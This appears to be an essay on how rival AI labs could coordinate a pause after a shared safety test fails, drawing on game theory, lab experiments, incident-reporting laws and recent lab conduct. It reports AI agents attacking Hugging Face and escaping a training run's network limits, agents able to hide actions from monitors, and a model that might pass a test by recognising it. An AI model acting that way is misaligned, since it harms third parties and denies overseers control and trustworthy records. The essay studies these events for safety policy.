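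Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people whose screens showed a count of 17 would stay put. Experiments suggest that people do care about the difference between private and public news, but don't carry the reasoning so far. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli and colleagues had participants play merchants who could earn more by working together but would lose out if they tried it alone. Participants tried to work together more often when a loudspeaker had announced the opportunity than when they had learned of it privately, even if they also knew that their partner had heard.

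The fiftieth confirmation matters mainly in theory, but steps 1 and 2 could easily happen on a real Friday night. Lab A's chief executive might have emailed a rival and received no reply when the board asks whether the rival is stopping too. Nobody would know, and a cautious board would wait until morning.

### Confident enough

In the same year as Rubinstein, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a remedy in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*. They replaced knowledge with belief held with probability at least p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. They proved that when p is close to 1, players can do almost as well as they would with full common knowledge.

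The labs only need an event that can't happen without making everyone at least p sure that it has happened, so nobody has to check the endless list. Suppose a neutral office sends one notice to the duty officers of all five labs at noon on Saturday, and each officer has an independent 99% chance of reading it at once. If Lab C's officer has read it, the chance that the other four have too is 0.99⁴, or 96%. The same is true for the other officers, so whenever all five have read the notice, each is 96% sure that all five have. The fact is then common 0.96-belief, without anyone having to confirm anything.

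If the others withdraw with probability q, a lab that withdraws gains $50 million with probability q and loses $60 million otherwise. On average, it gains money when q is above 60 / (60 + 50), or about 55%. The email exchange can never make a lab more than 49.75% sure that the others will withdraw, but the notice can make it 96% sure. That would be enough even if the loss from withdrawing alone were 20 times the gain from withdrawing together, though not if it were 30 times.

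Under Monderer and Samet's result, it is reasonable for all five labs to withdraw, but it is also reasonable for all of them to read the notice and ignore it if each expects the others to. The notice therefore has to refer to something the labs have already agreed to do.

### What a trigger should look like

A trigger should therefore be public, simultaneous and hard to dispute. "Public" here means that everyone who must act can see the trigger and can see that the others have seen it. A conference call with a roll call achieves this in two minutes, because each duty officer hears the other four answer.

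The notice should go out to everyone at the same time. Otherwise, a lab that hears two hours before its rival can use that time to offer the rival's nervous customers a deal, and the lab that hears last may suspect that the others arranged the delay.

A trigger should describe an event and leave out opinions about it, so that it is hard to dispute. Lab E's lawyer would find little to dispute in "Two labs ran the agreed procedure, and the test missed the behaviour in more than one run in ten", but he could argue for days over "The test may no longer be reliable".

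A sensitive trigger will produce false alarms. Suppose engineers at the five labs see 100 odd results a year that might mean the shared test has failed, and only five are real failures. When a lab checks its own odd result, it always recognises a real failure but wrongly confirms one in ten of the others. If one lab's confirmation were enough to set off the alarm, there would be about 14 or 15 alarms a year, only a third of them real. If a second lab with the same error rate also had to confirm, there would be about six, five of them real.

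By the earlier estimate, three days off the market would cost each lab about $43 million, or $214 million for all five. False alarms would then cost the labs about $2 billion a year under the one-lab rule and about $200 million under the two-lab rule. That is a strong argument for requiring a second lab, as the specimen does, although the saving shrinks if both labs run the same faulty code. Requiring a third lab would save at most about another $180 million a year and could use up half a day of the 72 hours.

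A public alarm can also cause panic and help attackers, who learn of a flaw in a test before anyone has fixed it. People who find flaws in ordinary software usually tell the maker privately and publish once there is a fix. The labs can keep most of the benefits of this practice if all five learn immediately that the test has failed, but only the people repairing it learn exactly how to get past it.

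### Hugging Face, 11 July to 26 August 2026

The breach of Hugging Face shows how long it can take to recognise an event that anyone would want on a list of triggers. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. OpenAI's role was public by 18 August at the latest, when it announced that it had paused some of its training. On 26 August it published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, published their own.

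OpenAI was the only company that could have stopped the agents, but for nine days it didn't know they were responsible. Hugging Face, the victim, had gone public four days before OpenAI found out. Hugging Face could see the damage and OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done, but neither could recognise the whole event alone. An agreement that waited for a lab to report its own accident would have started its 72-hour clock nine days late.

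After 20 July the obstacle was different. Any other lab that ran similar evaluations had a reason to check them that same day. A full account took 37 more days, which is not unreasonable for an investigation that outsiders had to check, but a two-sentence warning to rivals on 20 July would have been enough. The victim also needs a way to contact the labs. If Hugging Face had been able to reach the duty officer of every frontier lab on 16 July and ask them all to check whether their agents had accessed its servers, OpenAI might have found the answer sooner.

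### Anthropic's lattice results, November 2026

Encryption protects messages and bank transfers with mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. Large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, could solve the problems behind today's main methods, so the American standards agency NIST has approved replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a quantum method that solves some lattice problems faster than any previously known method, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses.

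Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with several cryptographers who later formed a review body (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). The American government received drafts the same day (Otto, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026). The secret held until 26 November, when *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough (Knodel, *How to Respond Not if but When*, 2026). The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical result was coming but would not endanger systems in use (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). He was also "virtually certain" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both were withholding breakthroughs (CryptoPotato, *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims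 Overhyped*).

On Sunday 29 November a website appeared for the Cryptography Incident Review Group, with the names of 21 respected cryptographers and a statement marked "Forthcoming". Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to it, then explained that the group was independent and that his post was not a hint. Anthropic did not answer questions, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that he had heard "from a few people" that a lab had broken 2048-bit RSA, the method that protects online banking, according to *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* (Metz). No lab had done so, but within three days people were describing a result that threatened nothing in use as a threat to every bank account.

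Anthropic published four papers late on Monday 30 November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group issued its statement the same day. Using the new attack on even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2 to the power 1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The group expected others to improve the attack but advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards.

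The handling drew more criticism than the mathematics. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Ciaran Martin, Britain's former cybersecurity chief, told CNN that the affair was a circus and blamed both governments and AI companies for leaving the rumours unanswered, according to Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken*. Other experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal.

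Anthropic and the cryptographers got a good deal right. They had two weeks to check the work, and the independent assessment was ready on the evening the papers came out. Knodel defends the wait, arguing that responsible communication sometimes means saying nothing yet, and blames impatient commentators. She also notes that a body cryptographers had created to give calm advice instead set off more speculation, because people took its existence as evidence of a catastrophe.

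It is hard for people to be patient when they have just heard that their savings may be at risk. By Sunday the public could tell that something had happened but not what, which was the worst position to leave them in. The group could have avoided this by publishing its website and its statement together. Better still, the group could have been set up a year earlier, so that nobody would have read anything into its website.

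It is less clear whether Anthropic should have spoken over the weekend. It could have said in one sentence that no system in use was at risk, without revealing anything it didn't publish two days later. But Aaronson had said much the same on Friday, and the rumours had grown anyway. Once a company denies one rumour, people will also treat its silence about the next as a confession. Anthropic's share price rose 15 percent amid the speculation, according to Metz, so investors at least weren't panicking, and some readers would have suspected that a denial was aimed at the stock market. The same sentence would probably have been more convincing from the review group or an official in Washington.

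When officials did speak, their messages were inconsistent. On 2 December three American agencies said jointly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. On the same day one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries part of a "significant threat" and told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption immediately. An official said that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's, but would not say which companies had made it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

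The two statements can be reconciled, although Semblen's *NSA urges faster post-quantum encryption upgrade*, a comparison of news coverage, notes that Reuters could not do so. Replacing encryption takes years, and spies can store messages now to read later, so an agency can urge quick action on a danger that isn't immediate. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies then backed the government's advice in a joint statement. Bitcoin fell after the joint statement, by about 12 percent in a day according to one outlet cited by Semblen and by just over 5 percent according to another. Some of that fall may have been a sensible response to real news, but if two governments had to announce a failed safety test, they should probably agree on one text first.

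### Duties to report

Several laws oblige labs to tell officials about AI incidents. As of early December 2026 they stand as follows.

| Where | What a lab must report | How soon | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", mainly deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police |
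| New York, from 1 January 2027 | A list close to California's | 72 hours after the lab establishes an incident or has good reason to believe in one | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| European Union, since August 2025 | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code gives between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |
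| US federal government | No general duty in statute; the White House task force told labs in October to report incidents | No deadline in statute | The task force |

Most of these duties begin only after someone has suffered harm, and in the test-failure case nobody has. California's closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If Lab A's model behaved well because it recognised the test, a lawyer could argue that it had deceived the lab. If the test contained the wrong questions, the model deceived no one and there is probably nothing to report.

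The EU's voluntary code comes closer. Companies that sign it must update a model's safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. A broken test would surely count. But the code gives them a reasonable time to do this, which could easily be longer than a weekend.

The deadlines would not have speeded up the response to the Hugging Face breach much either. Even if the breach counted as a critical safety incident in California, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it realised what its agents had done.

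These laws also direct reports to officials, and none requires a lab to warn its rivals. California keeps the reports out of its public records, though the agency may pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, but it also means that all five labs could report the same broken test to California and each still believe it was the only one.

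### What labs tell one another

The main channel between rivals is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the arrangement is voluntary and that the public knows very little about how it works. His list of members does not include xAI or the Chinese labs.

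A failed test that hasn't hurt anyone is a near miss. Felstead lists sharing information about incidents and near misses as one form of cooperation between labs, separate from the everyday exchange of methods and measurements. He wants labs to go further than the forum and deal with one another directly, because direct partners can make binding commitments. He is an advocate of cooperation, but there is a good precedent for his proposal. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Two labs that have done this before would need much less of Saturday to find out whether Lab A's result also appears at Lab B.

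Labs should also share results in which a system holds up. The Cryptography Incident Review Group urged them to report what they had tried, which encryption systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. The same details would help in the test-failure case. If Lab C has spent six hours trying to reproduce the failure on two models and succeeded on only one, Lab D can save a night's work by starting with the kind of model on which the failure appeared. Companies seldom volunteer such results, because competitors can also use a list of failed attempts to decide which lines of research to skip.

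### Who would hear about the failed test, and when

Suppose again that Lab A finds the failure at noon on Friday and that the labs have only today's arrangements. A dozen engineers know by lunchtime. Any outside evaluators working inside Lab A may know too, but their contracts may not let them tell other labs. The chief executive and the lawyers hear in the evening and spend the night asking whether the result is a mistake. On Saturday morning Lab A rings Labs B and C, where it has friends, and asks them to try, in confidence, to reproduce the failure. Lab B reproduces it by noon.

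Under the specimen, all five labs now have twelve hours to stop releases. But Lab D and Lab E don't know that, and the specimen doesn't require anyone to tell them. It requires each lab to say when it has stopped, which only makes sense if they all know why. A careful drafter would add that a lab confirming a failure must notify every party at once. Otherwise, D and E may hear on Saturday evening from an engineer with a friend at Lab B, and the account may be exaggerated by then, as it was with the lattice results.

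The two governments may hear nothing before the 72 hours run out at noon on Monday. California's deadline would fall two weeks later. Even if New York's law were already in force, Lab A could lawfully wait until Tuesday. The law would give it 72 hours from noon on Saturday, when Lab B confirmed the suspicion. The host government will probably hear sooner, because Lab A's chief executive has an official's phone number and some reason to call. The second government will hear only if the first government, a lab or a reporter calls. The rival state would learn officially only if Washington used the incident channel it set up with Beijing in September. Otherwise it would learn from the news or its spies.

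With a notice system, the same weekend could go differently. Lab B confirms the failure at noon on Saturday and tells a standing panel of outside testers, much like the cryptographers' group but already well known. At one o'clock the panel calls the duty officers of all five labs and both governments, reads out a short notice, says which version of the test has failed, and takes a roll call. By five past one, each lab knows that the twelve hours have started and has heard its rivals acknowledge it. That evening the panel and both governments release a joint public statement. They say that a safety test has a fault, that the labs have stopped releasing models that relied on it, and whether anyone is known to have been harmed, but not how to get past the test. If the alarm turns out to be false, the panel can withdraw the notice in another call to all of them at once.

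The panel should have made calls before Saturday's. If it rang all seven every week, mostly to report that nothing had happened, the duty officers would know one another's voices, and a journalist who learned that the labs had been on the phone together would not have found anything unusual.

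## Reasons to keep a promise that no one can enforce

By five past one on Saturday, all five labs know that the safety test has failed. Answering the roll call has cost them nothing, but withdrawing their models will cost each of them about $43 million every three days. Nobody has the power under the specimen agreement to fine a lab that keeps selling or to replace its managers. Lab E's choice will depend on what it expects the others to do and how much it would gain by selling while they don't.

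### One number apart

A lab's score for each outcome can combine money, lawsuits and its concern for safety. If all five labs stop, each scores 10. A lab that stops while any rival carries on scores 0, because it loses customers and the danger remains. A lab that carries on scores 6, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the others to.

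Let p be Lab B's estimate of the probability that all four rivals will stop. Stopping is worth 10p to B on average and carrying on is worth 6, so B should stop if p is above 60%. If the four decide independently, B has to think each of them about 88% likely to stop, because 0.88⁴ is 0.60. At 85% each, the chance that all four stop is only 52%, so B would carry on even though it thinks each rival will probably stop.

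The score of 0 is harsh. If stopping still earned B 5 points when just one rival held out, B would need to think each rival only about 79% likely to stop. It would also help if the four did not decide independently. If B expects them all to make the same choice because they have heard the same notice and the same roll call, it needs to be only 60% sure that they will all stop.

In this game, it is stable for everyone to stop, because a lab that carried on alone would get 6 points instead of 10. It is also stable for everyone to carry on, because a lab that stopped alone would get 0 points instead of 6. Five labs that would all prefer to stop together can therefore spend the weekend selling a dangerous product, even if none of them is greedy.

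Now suppose that a lab scores 12 if it carries on while all the others stop, because it gains their customers. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If Lab E's rivals all stop, E scores 12 by carrying on and 10 by stopping. If they don't, it scores 6 by carrying on and 0 by stopping. E does better by carrying on whatever its rivals do, and if all five labs reason this way, each scores 6 instead of 10.

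Lab A can't tell from outside whether Lab E is afraid of stopping alone or wants the other labs' customers. A call from the other four might persuade E to stop if it's afraid, but if it wants their customers, E would learn from the same call that this is a good time to carry on.

A danger that threatens all the labs can turn the dilemma back into an assurance game, because the lone seller is at risk too. Suppose Lab E would lose 40 points in a serious accident. If carrying on makes an accident more than 5% likely, E's expected loss is greater than the 2 extra points it hoped to gain. The banks that rescued Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 were in roughly this position, since its collapse would have hurt any that refused to pay.

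### Whether there will be a next time

Rivals who expect to meet again have another reason to keep their word. Suppose that after each crisis there is a fixed chance of another one, and that if any lab breaks the agreement, nobody will ever stop again. Lab E gains 2 points by breaking it today, but loses 4 in every later crisis because it scores 6 instead of 10. If the chance of another crisis is one third, E can expect half a later crisis on average (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 and so on), so it expects to lose 2 points, the same amount it gained. The promise is therefore worth keeping only if the chance of another crisis exceeds one third.

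It would be strange for the four honest labs to punish Lab E by never stopping again, because they would have to sell dangerous models to do it. They might more plausibly refuse to stop in the next crisis and then forgive Lab E. Lab E would then lose 4 points once, and only if there is another crisis, so the threat gives it a reason to keep its promise only if the chance of another crisis exceeds a half.

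Some crises may be the last time the parties deal with each other. A lab close to bankruptcy doesn't care much about its standing next year, and a lab that expects to be permanently ahead within days doesn't need its rivals' goodwill. Someone who believes that AI will soon build its own successors has good reason to fear an accident, but also to think that the parties will deal with each other only a few more times.

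In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a one-time race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much care to take, knowing that care slows it down and that a careless winner may cause a disaster. They found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, the danger also grew as the teams learned more about one another, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much care it must give up to win. The model is now mostly of historical interest, because its teams compete for a single prize, while today's labs have sold one AI system after another without any of them winning outright. But it still describes a lab whose leaders think the next system will decide the race.

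Uncertainty about when the game will end has mixed effects. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) asked groups of volunteers to avert a shared loss without knowing how long they had. The players reciprocated more, but their behaviour also became more polarised. If the same holds for labs, it matters a lot who moves first and in which direction.

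### Not knowing where the danger starts

People may all fear the same disaster and still do too little to avoid it if they don't know how much is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students in Germany, without telling them that the game was about the climate (*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 2012). Students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and up to ten at €1, and every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, and everyone knew that neither was binding.

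If the other nine players bought 15 chips each, a player who also bought 15 spent €6, got 75 cents back and avoided losing €15. This made it an assurance game, in which each player does best by contributing if the others do. Eight of the ten groups reached the 150-chip target, and in each of the two that failed, a single player had broken a pledge. In another version, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, and all ten groups reached the target.

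Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was random, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had only a 7% chance of escaping it. On average, these students proposed a higher group target than the students who knew the threshold (166 chips against 152) and pledged slightly more each, but they bought about half as many chips. Their questionnaire answers suggest this was because many used their proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute.

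In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They tested ten groups on each of five ranges, all centred on 150 chips.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
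| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10; each of the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

(The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same games.)

An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5 cents it earns back. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of ten chips, each extra chip within the range cuts the risk of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, each chip cuts the risk by only five points, which is worth 75 cents. Expensive chips are therefore no longer worth buying for an individual once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips (15 divided by 0.95). They are still worth buying for the group, because all ten members share the benefit. A slightly wider range therefore turned an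 assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, although the students feared the same loss and had the same money.

A known threshold doesn't guarantee success. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online to play a ten-round game in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and stood to lose 90% of whatever was left if the group contributed too little. Every group succeeded when it knew it needed 100 tokens, half of what it owned, but only 64% did when they knew they needed 150. Other groups learned halfway through that the threshold was probably much closer than they had thought. They then gave more, but only 36% reached 150 tokens even when the warning was precise to within five tokens. Among groups that had faced a vague threshold of 100 to 200 from the start, 28% reached 150, and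 the difference could easily be chance.

Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, and many people in the industry doubt that any such level is near. The students in the experiment at least knew the range in which the threshold lay, and that every number in it was equally likely. If the results carry over, companies will agree that there is a danger, announce ambitious goals and do less than they announced. Their disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be will matter less than not knowing the threshold. Applying the results to companies is still a stretch, because students playing for a few euros have no shareholders, lawyers or engineers who might resign.

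A failed safety test makes this problem worse just when the labs most need to cooperate. Before Friday each lab thought it knew its models were on the safe side of the line, but afterwards it is no longer sure. Suppose an accident would cost Lab B $2 billion. If B thinks its model adds one percentage point to the risk of an accident, withdrawing the model is worth $20 million to B, less than the $43 million it would lose by doing so for three days. If its engineers find on Saturday that the figure is five points, withdrawing is worth $100 million, and B should do it whatever the others do. The first twelve hours are therefore better spent reproducing the failure than arguing about who should stop.

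The labs can also set their own threshold for action: a failure confirmed by two labs. Everyone can tell whether that has happened, wherever the real danger begins. But a company that ignores a confirmed failure does not automatically suffer for it, so someone else has to impose a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. Large customers could similarly write into their contracts that they will not use a model whose maker ignores notice of a confirmed failure.

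### The companies' record

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be the rival having a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details to be settled case by case.

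OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has not publicly named one that is. Two labs that each doubt the other's values will never assist each other, however close either comes. OpenAI also no longer puts the charter first. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says five core principles guide its work, starting with "democratization". Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports a smaller change, which a scholar of charities noticed in the company's tax filing for 2024. The mission had once been to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The deletion proves little about how OpenAI behaves, but it makes it harder for anyone to hold the company to the old wording.

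Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that AI developers' policies shared. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped the unconditional pledge, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

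The old pledge committed Anthropic to accept the payoff of 0 in the assurance game if it had to, and its rivals may never have believed that it would. Defenders of the new policy argue that a company does more good by publishing its risks, inviting outsiders to judge its safety case and saying what the whole industry would have to do. But the new condition is odd. A lab in an assurance game stops if the others will stop too, whereas Anthropic's policy lets it stop when it would lose little by stopping. Two equally advanced labs that both followed this policy would have no obligation to stop, even if each knew the other was willing.

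OpenAI has since stopped twice without waiting for anyone else. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it took a two-week break from the training that prepares models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent slipped past the network restrictions on a training run and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 22 September, two days after the agent's escape, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. A lab that believed it was in a prisoner's dilemma would not have stopped. But both pauses followed OpenAI's own accidents, when officials and journalists were watching it closely, so carrying on would have been unusually damaging. The pauses are better evidence that a lab will stop after hurting someone than at a rival's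 request.

Anthropic's six-week delay is different because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Its leaders consider six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to UA.News.

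*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since outsiders saw neither the original start date nor any proof of the new one. Anthropic had disclosed the delay before it made headlines, listing it as a risk to investors in its stock-market listing documents on 26 October. The newsletter argues that something really was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus can land a company in court. It also notes that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. That is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the shares that day, but it does not support the idea that investors punish a company for waiting.

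Holding back a finished product is probably a bigger sacrifice. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So a lab can accept a real loss alone. But none of these pauses shows what a lab will do when a competitor's discovery threatens its products and its own models have hurt nobody.

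### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Because both made the promise on the same day, it is the best test so far of whether rivals match each other. Later that month Anthropic said it was working on a partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and it announced METR's access 33 days after the promise. OpenAI announced its own arrangements after 65 days.

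The negotiations were hard. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what the reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. In CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

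| | Anthropic with METR, from October | OpenAI with its four assessors, from November |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff with company computers and office space | Pilots, among them six Apollo staff for four months and a six-week study by Transluce |
| What they can examine | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Material chosen for each study; METR's first covers one large training run |
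| What they can't | Customer data, legally privileged papers and the design of the models | The company's internal chat; they may also talk only to some of the staff |
| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow cuts, and METR can object to them in public | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI can ask to cut confidential details, and must attest to some of what its staff say |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best that any evaluator has obtained. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published a letter arguing that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with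 the labs they assess.

Critics complain that OpenAI did not keep its promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the four assessors but says that their access is nothing like an employee's and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see the arrangement as a retreat from what Altman promised. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors needed to, when Altman had already promised it publicly. The published terms support the three researchers on access, though people whom a company has just fired are not neutral witnesses. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the pilots as part of meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which were weaker than Altman's promise, and didn't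 mention the promise.

Similarly, most of the students in Magdeburg who didn't know where the threshold lay bought fewer chips than they had pledged. OpenAI may still deliver more, since it calls this a first phase and plans a longer study with Transluce in early 2027.

Limited access is still useful. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. The public got a short summary of a 61-page report, and the terms of the trial barred the evaluators from saying what OpenAI had cut from the report.

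"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right about auditing a whole company, but six people could probably establish a single fact, such as whether a particular model is still running.

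### Conditional pledges and small steps

A lab in the assurance game most fears stopping alone. It can remove that fear by promising to stop only if the others do. If every lab waits for another to go first, none will stop, so the promises need to take effect together. Each lab could tell the panel of testers by six o'clock on Saturday whether it is ready to stop, and the panel could announce at six whether all five are ready. A lab that declares itself ready then expects either 10 points or 6, and no longer risks 0.

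A promise that takes effect only if every lab joins gives the most reluctant lab a veto. In June Tech Trenches described an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept". That criticism is partly justified. If each of five labs independently has a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all five are ready is 59%. If the agreement takes effect with any four, the chance rises to 92%. But the fifth lab could then stay out and take its rivals' customers, so the labs would want this version only if they thought a hold-out would be too frightened, or too closely watched, to do that.

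Conditional pledges also don't remove the 12-point payoff for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that wants its rivals' customers will declare itself ready to pause sales, then keep selling when the pause begins.

Breaking the stop into short stages helps with both problems. Suppose the labs divide the 72 hours into six twelve-hour stages, each worth a sixth of the scores in the assurance game. A lab that stops for the first stage and finds that a rival hasn't can go back to selling and still earn 5 of the 6 points it would have had. It should stop if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that all the others will too. That requires each of its four rivals to be about 67% reliable, compared with 88% for a single decision covering the whole weekend. This assumes that everyone can tell from what the labs do in the first twelve hours what they will do in the rest.

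That assumption may well fail. A lab can stop on Saturday night, when few customers are buying, and start selling again on Monday morning, when demand is higher. If everybody knows which stage is the last, a lab in a prisoner's dilemma has no future to protect in that stage, so it will sell. Its rivals can work that out, so they have no reason to hold back in the stage before, and so on back to Saturday. People in experimental games don't usually reason that far, and tend to cooperate until close to the end. But the last stage here would be Monday, when the most money is at stake. Some dangers also can't be stopped in instalments. If a model has already helped someone to plan an attack, a twelve-hour pause won't undo that.

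Stages let the labs renew their promises as they learn more. In the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, players pledged at the start and again halfway through. The first pledges did little to predict what a group would eventually contribute, but the second predicted it well. The labs' declarations from last spring are probably less reliable than what their duty officers say on Saturday evening, once they know how bad the failure is.

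A small group can also take the first step. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017) note in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* that many people read the joint American and Chinese announcement on emissions as an attempt to spur less eager governments. Labs A and B, which have both seen the failure, could stop before the rest and say so. This would give Lab E some reassurance if that is what it is waiting for, but it would give Lab E a two-day head start if it wants their customers.

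### Being seen to comply

The prospect of another crisis gives a lab a reason to keep its promise only if its rivals can find out that it cheated. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Lab E kept its promise if the chance of another crisis exceeded one third, assuming its rivals would always notice cheating. If they notice only half the time, the chance has to exceed one half, and if they notice a quarter of the time, it has to exceed two thirds.

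Rivals can easily check whether Lab E is selling a model by opening an account on Sunday and asking the model a question. They can't see internal use or training, but an evaluator already working inside the lab could confirm that it had switched a model off. METR has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies agreed beforehand, it could tell each that the other had stopped without revealing how the other's models work. The published terms cover investigations and reports, which take weeks or months, so they would need an added clause for checks over a weekend.

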